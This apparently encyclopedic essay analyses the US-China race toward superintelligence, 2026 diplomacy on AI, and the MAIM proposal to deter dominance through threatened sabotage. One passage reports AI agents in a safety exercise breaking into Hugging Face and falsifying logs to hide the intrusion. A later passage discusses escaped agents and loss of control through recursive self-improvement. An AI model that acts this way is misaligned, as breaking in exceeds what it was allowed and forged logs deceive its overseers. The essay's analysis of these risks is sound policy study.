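Supporters of a race think the prize is large, the danger manageable and the rival unwilling to stop. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, described the United States as competing for "global dominance" in AI. It said the country with the largest AI industry and user base would set world standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The plan proposed to cut regulation, build data centres faster, sell American AI to allies and tighten export controls on rivals. It also proposed research into how to understand and control AI, and government tests of the most capable systems. The plan treated some of the dangers as serious, but as ones the United States could deal with while racing.

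A country can gain industrial strength and influence over standards gradually, without reaching a particular milestone before its rivals. The plan therefore did not rely on gaining a sudden, decisive advantage, as the strategy Katzke and Futerman had criticised did.

President Trump later made the prize sound closer to all-or-nothing. He told reporters on 20 November 2026 that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. SI stands for "super intelligence", but his administration uses the term for all AI, so he may not have meant systems far beyond human ability. That month he also called the technology "almost completely good" but conceded that it had "some bad elements", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

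Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, gave a more specific reason for racing. He said Chinese AI models were behind any AI-based attack people saw, and the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier. This argument does not depend on the race having an end, because a country that stopped improving its AI could become easier to attack within months.

But Bessent was wrong about where the attacks came from. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Better American AI can help defend against Chinese attacks, but it can also be a source of attacks.

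The strongest part of the case for racing is the claim that a rival would not stop. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that the United States was ahead but that China was close enough to believe it could catch up, according to VOA. In the invented example, an American government that expected China to continue would be right to continue too. This defeats the argument for a unilateral halt, but it does not show that both countries would reject an agreement if each could verify the other's compliance.

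A lead may also give the leader time for safety. This fits Armstrong and colleagues' result that a leader with a large and well-known lead has no reason to skimp on safety. Katzke and Futerman reply that the same lead gives a rival reason to attack or steal. Bessent said that China was "probably many years behind" in AI chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If he is right, and if chips decide the race, the United States could slow down for months without losing. If China is close behind, the United States has little time for safety before China catches up.

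### Racing against someone who is not there

*Are You Really in a Race?* (2022), by the University of Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield, uses the history of the bomb to warn against assuming the worst about a rival. The Manhattan Project's scientists were racing a German programme that was not close to building a bomb. By the middle of 1942, German officials had decided against an all-out effort. Allied intelligence had good evidence by late 1944 that Germany had no bomb, but the American project continued, and Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist known to have left for that reason. Belfield's other example is the missile gap of the late 1950s, when Americans feared a Soviet lead that did not exist.

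The scientists' fear was reasonable in 1941, because chemists in Berlin had discovered fission and nobody in America knew what Germany was doing with it. The mistake was easier to avoid once the evidence had changed, but by then the project had thousands of staff and was hard to stop.

In the invented example with a 60 percent chance of disaster, a state that races against a rival that has stopped gets −20, when it could have had 10 by stopping too. A state that stops because it trusts a rival that is in fact racing gets −80, when it could have had −50 by racing. Each mistake lowers the state's payoff by 30, so racing by mistake is no safer than stopping by mistake. At a 30 percent chance of disaster, racing is the better choice whether the rival races or stops, so knowing what the rival is doing would not change the decision. Belfield's lesson matters most to governments that already think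 the danger is very high.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

The world saw at Hiroshima what one atomic bomb could do, but nobody has built a superintelligence, and experts disagree about how hard one would be to control. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence that AI agents can act against their developers' wishes and hide it, but it is much weaker evidence that a future system could defeat an army.

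This disagreement matters because one government that thinks disaster is unlikely is enough to keep a race going. Suppose one state puts the chance of disaster at 5 percent and the other at 60. The first races whatever its rival does. The second knows this, so it races too, although it thinks both will probably be ruined. By the late 1960s, secret studies in Washington and Moscow had both found that a nuclear war would be a catastrophe for their own country, but there is no comparable agreement about superintelligence.

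AI also benefits its builders before the race is over. Each improvement can bring in customers and help with research or medicine, whereas a half-finished bomb is useless. These early benefits make AI development harder to stop, since companies and voters would notice what they had given up. But they could also make a limited agreement easier to accept. If states gave up only the most powerful systems and kept most of the benefits, mutual restraint might be worth 60 instead of 10. The example would then become an assurance game once the chance of disaster passed 20 percent.

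Private companies build most advanced AI, whereas governments have owned all the nuclear weapons. If Washington and Beijing agreed to slow down, they would still have to make their own companies comply. Those companies also race each other, so there are more than two teams. Merging companies would reduce the number of teams, as Armstrong and colleagues recommend, but it would also concentrate power, which worries Katzke and Futerman.

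*Today's AI Threat*, published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, compares the danger of AI to nuclear winter rather than nuclear war. It argues that a 2023 statement by hundreds of AI experts, which put the risk of extinction from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war, encourages the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race more dangerous. It says AI is more likely to cause harms that spread from one system to another, such as disinformation that weakens trust and then elections.

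Gradual harm better describes the damage AI is already doing, but it also weakens the claim that a race has no winner, because some countries could still come out ahead. Such losses can be very unequal. In the harvest figures for nuclear winter, the United States lost almost no food in a war that cut Russia's supply by more than half. The invented example assumes a disaster that ruins everyone equally, and the argument needs something close to that.

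### The calls to slow down in 2026

In 2026 some of the people building advanced AI asked for a slower race. Employees of AI companies backed the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, and on 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Two years earlier he had wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", a phrase Katzke and Futerman quote as an example of the thinking behind a race.

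The news agency ANI reported that Amodei now proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed only to the first. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat.

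The companies committed to letting in evaluators, the step that sets them back least in a race. Evaluators may find faults and so lower the chance of disaster, and a company can let them in without losing its place. But a company that slows down falls behind unless the others slow down too.

The American government has taken a similar approach. Six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have signed a voluntary accord with the White House. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and aimed to have board committees review their compliance by the end of January 2027. These measures concern how the companies build AI and don't limit how fast they build it.

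### What Washington and Beijing agreed

According to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), the US and Chinese governments agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that they had held the first session by late September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, Campbell (2026) thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but saw room for cooperation on AI's worst dangers.

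Something like that happened when Xi Jinping visited Washington that week. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts. The two governments agreed to set up a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and Beijing called it the "AI Dialogue".

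Experts told VOA that the channel might cover an agent that breaks into computers in the other country, or an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first need a system for making its companies report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on which ones to share.

In a November speech, Bessent said the dialogue should also help the two countries share methods for testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Straits Times and VOA reported an understanding between the leaders but no separate session of the dialogue. Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on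 its own. The next day Trump announced that the two countries would set up "joint guardrails" because the technology "may be too super", but he gave no details, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026).

The military understanding did not appear in any written statement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* points out that China's account said AI should stay under human control but mentioned no limits on military systems. Joe Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons, so the new understanding is broader, if both sides mean it. Neither government has explained what counts as a major action or how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

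These steps deal mainly with accidents and with AI in war, the danger Markey wrote about, but they could also make a race somewhat safer. In the invented example, cutting the chance of disaster from 50 to 40 percent raises the value of mutual racing from −37.5 to −25. But it also raises the value of racing alone from 0 to 20, which is more than restraint is worth. This turns an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. A race becomes less harmful to both countries, but an agreement to stop becomes harder to keep. Kahn's shelters had the same drawback. They would have saved lives in a war but made a first strike more tempting.

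In 1985 Reagan and Gorbachev also promised not to seek military superiority, but the understandings of 2026 include no such promise about AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American government further limited China's access to advanced chips, and the day after the meeting Bessent said of the AI race, "We must stay ahead." In early December, days before Trump and Xi were due to meet again, a senior Pentagon official said that the United States wanted "strategic stability" with China but still insisted on a "favorable balance of power" in the region, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026).

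## The 2025 proposal to deter an AI race by threat of sabotage

Two states may both want to avoid a race to superintelligence but not trust each other to stay out of one. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed that fear of sabotage could take the place of trust. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group; Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI. They described what they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which any state that seeks AI dominance can expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeds. They believe the United States and China are already in something like this condition.

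### Why a rival's success and its failure are both dangerous

A rival that builds superintelligence and keeps control of it may gain what Hendrycks and colleagues call a "strategic monopoly", with weapons or defences that cancel other states' nuclear deterrents. If the rival loses control, the system could harm everyone. Other states therefore have a reason to stop the project even if they cannot tell which outcome is more likely.

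Suppose a state values domination by its rival at −60 and a superintelligence that nobody controls at −100. If the rival has a 70 percent chance of keeping control, letting it finish means an expected loss of 72. Even if better safety research raised that chance to 100 percent, the expected loss would still be 60, so making a project safer does not remove other states' reason to sabotage it.

To remove that reason, the leading state would also have to convince its rivals that it would not use its advantage against them. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explores how the United States might do this to make a preventive war less likely. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) doubt that assurances would be enough. Russia, for example, would take little comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

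Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to design their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person. Even if progress became only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. A country that started this six months before its rival would make five years of progress, at the old rate, before its rival began.

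*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that humans would probably lose control if AI systems were left to develop better AI at full speed, but that officials might accept a risk of 10% or more of this happening if the alternative seemed to be losing to a rival. By contrast, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three in a million chance that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

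### From espionage to attacks on data centres

Hendrycks and colleagues set out an example of how a state might escalate against a rival's project:

1. spying on its developers;
2. covert sabotage to slow or spoil the work;
3. open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply;
4. physical attacks on the same sites;
5. wider hostilities, including threats to targets that have nothing to do with AI.

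*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, and that no state is likely to be able to protect its AI project fully. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre against hypersonic missiles. Building one underground would take three to five times as long and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could interfere during construction.

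The proposal also draws on nuclear strategy for ways to keep the arrangement stable. States would tell each other which acts would provoke which responses, so that nobody mistook a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They would build large data centres far from cities, as they did with missile silos. They would also agree not to fortify the data centres, following the precedent of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited missile defences so that each side stayed vulnerable to retaliation.

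Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that companies have security that could keep out well-financed terrorists, but not the stronger kind that could withstand the most capable states. That fits MAIM, which works only if rivals can get into a company's systems to sabotage them. But a spy who can do that may also be able to copy them.

Inspections would help states tell a dangerous project from an ordinary commercial one. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors might one day examine a site's code and report only whether it was following the rules, without revealing secrets. They hope the standoff will give states time to agree on a slow, internationally supervised path to superintelligence, with shared benefits, and they do not want it to last for decades.

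*Superintelligence Strategy* presents Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) as an analysis of a form of deterrence, not a call for attacks. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, found it unclear whether MAIM was a prediction or a recommendation. A commenter who defended the proposal conceded that this could have been clearer and said it was both, since states can already cripple each other's largest projects and should preserve that vulnerability as the technology changes.

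### How MAIM differs from mutual assured destruction

MAIM borrows its name from mutual assured destruction, or MAD, but differs from it at almost every point.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Act deterred | A nuclear attack | A bid to dominate others through AI |
| Timing of the response | After the attack | Before the capability exists |
| What a state must observe | Missiles or explosions | Research progress, often inside private companies |
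| Red line | The use of nuclear weapons | Not yet agreed; fully automated AI research is one candidate |
| Whether the threatened side can recover | Not from the loss of its cities | Often, by rebuilding the project |
| If deterrence fails | Both sides may be ruined | Sabotage and perhaps war, or a superintelligence that someone else controls or nobody does |

Under MAD, a state threatens to retaliate after an attack, so it can let its rival own thousands of warheads, which do no harm until they are used. A state that relies on MAIM threatens to sabotage its rival's AI project before the capability it fears exists, and so has to act on a forecast of what an unfinished system will be able to do.

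Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made MAD work, including a visible attack, a known attacker and weapons that survive a first strike and can be used to retaliate. They find all seven missing or doubtful in MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test, because MAIM is closer to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme than to nuclear retaliation. Sabotage can set back a project even if its owner never learns who was responsible, and the saboteur does not need weapons that survive a first strike. This answers the objections about known attackers and surviving weapons, but a saboteur still has to detect the danger in advance.

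MAIM therefore has more in common with General Groves's suggestion in 1946 that the United States destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to build atomic bombs. Hendrycks and colleagues note that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They did not, and China tested a bomb in 1964, which shows that a government can fear a rival's new weapon and still decide to tolerate it.

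*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formal model to explain why deterrence that works for nuclear weapons might fail in an AI race. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy, D the damage from retaliation if it does not, and I a fixed cost of attacking. Attacking is worthwhile only if the value of success exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. If I is 2 and D is 100, that threshold is 104 when π is 50 percent and 920 when π is 10 percent. A secure retaliatory force keeps π low, which makes attacking unattractive and waiting fairly safe.

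In the model's AI race, the follower cannot safely wait. If the leader succeeds, it dominates the follower completely, and if it loses control of its AI, both are ruined. The follower has no second strike in either case. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is meant to solve this problem by letting the follower sabotage the leader's project before it is finished.

### Whether sabotage would stop a project or only delay it

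A threat to disable a project deters its owner only if the owner expects to fail or to suffer serious consequences for trying. In *Refining MAIM*, an essay for the AI safety group Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis doubts that sabotage could guarantee failure. Developers who noticed interference could return to an earlier version of their system. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of those it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China regularly sabotage each other and both still advance, but more slowly. He admits that the sample is small.

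*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) examines how American authorities could stop a runaway AI system at home. It reports that backup power kept data centres running during two recent events that cut them off from the grid. A foreign state would worry less about American law but would find it harder to reach the machines.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raised a more basic objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state loses its AI programme whether it gives the programme up or has it sabotaged. Suppose winning is worth 100, and restraint and being sabotaged are each worth 10. Even if sabotage works 95 percent of the time, racing is worth 14.5 on average, compared with 10 for restraint, so the state may as well race.

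Deterrence needs a further penalty. If wasted money and a diplomatic crisis leave the owner of a sabotaged project at −20, racing and restraint are equally good when sabotage works 75 percent of the time. But if the owner can rebuild and try up to three times, with the same penalty for each failure, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 58 percent, and racing is worth about 23 on average, compared with 10 for restraint.

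Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it does not stop a determined rival. The rival would have to divert money from research to protection. It might also choose safer methods if its competitors threatened only the most dangerous ones. If it rejected talks and fortified its project, its intentions would be clearer. These are real advantages, and a delay could leave time for an agreement. But a slower race is a weaker result than the stalemate that the name MAIM suggests.

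### What a state can see and where it draws the line

In 2025 AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, published Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. Arnold argues that states could easily misjudge each other's progress. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that cost much less to develop than leading American ones. Work may also be spread across many laboratories, and a sudden breakthrough could leave little time to respond.

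Spying could itself cause trouble, since an agent who can monitor a project can also steal from it. Each government would also have a reason to hide its progress, perhaps with false information. Arnold thinks spying is currently easier for China because American companies have poor security, while Chinese companies are much harder to infiltrate.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these problems arise in any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. The uncertainty does arise in any such race, but under MAIM, a government would base an attack on that uncertain evidence. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect agreed inspections to replace spying over time. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to threaten sabotage but is supposed to get them by threatening sabotage. He suggests that the state might have to threaten something else instead, which would be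 more dangerous.

Verification is also technically harder for AI than it was for missiles. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors under the INF Treaty distinguished the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside, by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. No comparable measurement can yet show what an AI system will do.

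Even a state that could see all of a rival's AI work would have to decide where to draw the line. Hendrycks and Khoja propose drawing it at a recursion in which a huge fleet of AIs designs the next generation on its own. But companies can automate research one task at a time. Matthew Rendall and his co-authors write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering. If AI does half the research this year, 70 percent next year and 90 percent the year after, a rival has no obvious moment to object.

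Hendrycks and Khoja think some ambiguity is acceptable. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They never said exactly how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. The comparison only partly helps their case, because everyone can recognise a blackout, whereas a government could cross the line into automated research without anyone outside the laboratory knowing.

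Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Inspectors could monitor these more easily, and a state would have more time to respond. This would mean giving up, or at least delaying, some of the benefits of advanced AI, which Hendrycks and colleagues hoped to keep.

### One ambiguous training run

Suppose a state's spies report that a rival has gathered an unusual number of chips at one site, moved its best researchers there and started a very large training run. The rival could be making a commercial product or preparing a bid for dominance. Suppose also that ten of every 200 runs of this size are bids for dominance, and that the warning signs appear in nine of those ten and in 19 of the other 190. Then only nine of the 28 runs that show the signs, or 32 percent, are bids for dominance.

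The state can wait, ask for an inspection or turn to sabotage. The table gives invented values for each choice.

| | Ordinary run | Bid for dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | −100 |
| Ask for an inspection | −5 | −60 |
| Sabotage | −40 | −44 |

Sabotaging an ordinary run causes a serious crisis, worth −40. Sabotaging a real bid works 70 percent of the time and leaves a smaller crisis, worth −20. If it fails, the state loses 100, so the average is −44. If the state asks for an inspection first, it loses a little time and goodwill when the run is ordinary and the rival lets the inspectors in. A rival making a real bid refuses, and the state then turns to sabotage. The delay has cut the chance of success to 50 percent, so the average is −60.

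If the chance of a real bid is 32 percent, waiting is worth −32, asking for an inspection about −23 and sabotage about −41, so the state should ask. It should wait if the chance is below 11 percent and use sabotage if it is above 69 percent.

A state that always waited would miss all nine real bids, any of which might be disastrous. If it always used sabotage instead, it would attack 19 ordinary projects, whose owners might retaliate. Inspection is valuable because it can reduce both kinds of error.

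But an innocent rival may refuse inspectors too, to protect its trade or military secrets. If half of all innocent rivals refuse, and the state attacks them for it at a total loss of 45 each, asking is worth about −36. The state would do better to wait, even though it would miss the nine real bids. An inspector that revealed only whether a rival had kept the rules could make innocent rivals more willing to accept, so whether asking is worthwhile may depend on whether someone can build one.

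The speed of a recursion matters just as much. Abecassis worries that it could take only days or weeks, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. If the delay in asking for an inspection cut the chance of successful sabotage to 10 percent instead of 50, asking would be the best choice only when the chance of a real bid was between about 38 and 42 percent. At almost any other estimate of that chance, the state would have to choose between doing nothing and attacking.

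The rival can do the same calculation. If it expects an attack whenever its project looks suspicious, it has a reason to hide the project, finish it faster or attack first. Arnold fears this could lead to a spiral like the reciprocal fear of surprise attack that Schelling described in 1958.

### Whether states would dare to carry out the threat

Wildeford and Delaney point out that a threat of retaliation could deter sabotage. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war. The belief that nobody can win a nuclear war would then protect the racing state from sabotage.

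Schelling proposed solving a similar problem by threatening a risk of war instead of war itself. If American dominance is worth −60 to China and a nuclear war −100, China would not choose certain war to prevent that dominance. But it might launch a cyberattack with a 10 percent chance of leading to war, because the expected loss from that risk is only 10. A series of small steps can therefore make the threat more believable, but each step adds to the risk of war.

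Hendrycks and Khoja regard a bid for total dominance as the real aggression and sabotage as self-defence. Even if they are right, a state whose data centre is attacked is unlikely to agree. They also warn that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying its rivals' systems. MAIM is less mutual for such a country because it has little AI of its own to lose.

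Rendall and his co-authors find it hard to imagine that either the United States or China would go to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They think an attack would be much more likely if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very rapidly, and note that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis. Two of them, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, had argued in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that better AI could make projects much harder to sabotage secretly or through cyberattacks. If only missiles could still stop a project, the arrangement would become dangerously unstable.

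### Whether the standoff exists

Hendrycks and colleagues call MAIM "the default regime", meaning that states would end up in it even without a treaty. Wildeford and Delaney doubt this, because bombing a data centre would be a shocking response to training an AI model, which is normal business today. Governments may also not recognise superintelligence as a danger in time. Superintelligence may not even bring dominance, because progress might stay gradual, rivals might steal the leading system, or nuclear forces might survive whatever AI could do to them.

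Hendrycks and Khoja reply that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930 and that attitudes will change as the danger becomes clearer. Intelligence agencies need little encouragement to spy on foreign AI companies or prepare cyberattacks against them. They also argue that a lead of a few months would no longer look harmless once AI systems began improving AI without human help.

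Abecassis asked why governments were not already going beyond export restrictions to threaten or sabotage each other's projects. Covert sabotage might be going on without the public knowing, so the lack of visible attacks is weak evidence that none are happening. But deterrence works only if the rival knows about the threat, so secret preparations may help a state carry out sabotage later but cannot deter a rival now. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, the columnist Andreas Kluth compares the present race to a game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other, and doubts that it is as stable as Cold War deterrence was.

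Neither Washington nor Beijing appears to have adopted MAIM or formally rejected it. The Center for AI Safety has campaigned for policymakers to adopt it. American policy has mostly emphasised winning the race. The Common Dreams opinion article *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026) points to an executive order of November 2025 that compared the task in AI to the Manhattan Project. The order's programme concerns AI for scientific research and is not the open bid for a monopoly that Hendrycks and colleagues warned would provoke sabotage, though a suspicious rival might not see much difference between the two.

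At their September 2026 summit, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, which resembles one of MAIM's stabilising measures. If an American AI agent escaped and broke into a Chinese data centre, a quick warning could keep the Chinese government from mistaking the accident for sabotage. Before the summit, The Standard's *Guardrails for the machine age* had called for strict containment of AI that improves itself. The two governments announced neither such a limit nor an agreement to leave their data centres vulnerable.

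MAIM depends on rivals being able and willing to attack American data centres. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda published in July 2026, instead calls for a strategy to deter hostile acts against American AI assets. It warns that publicly naming data centres as strategic assets could draw attention to their value and weakness.
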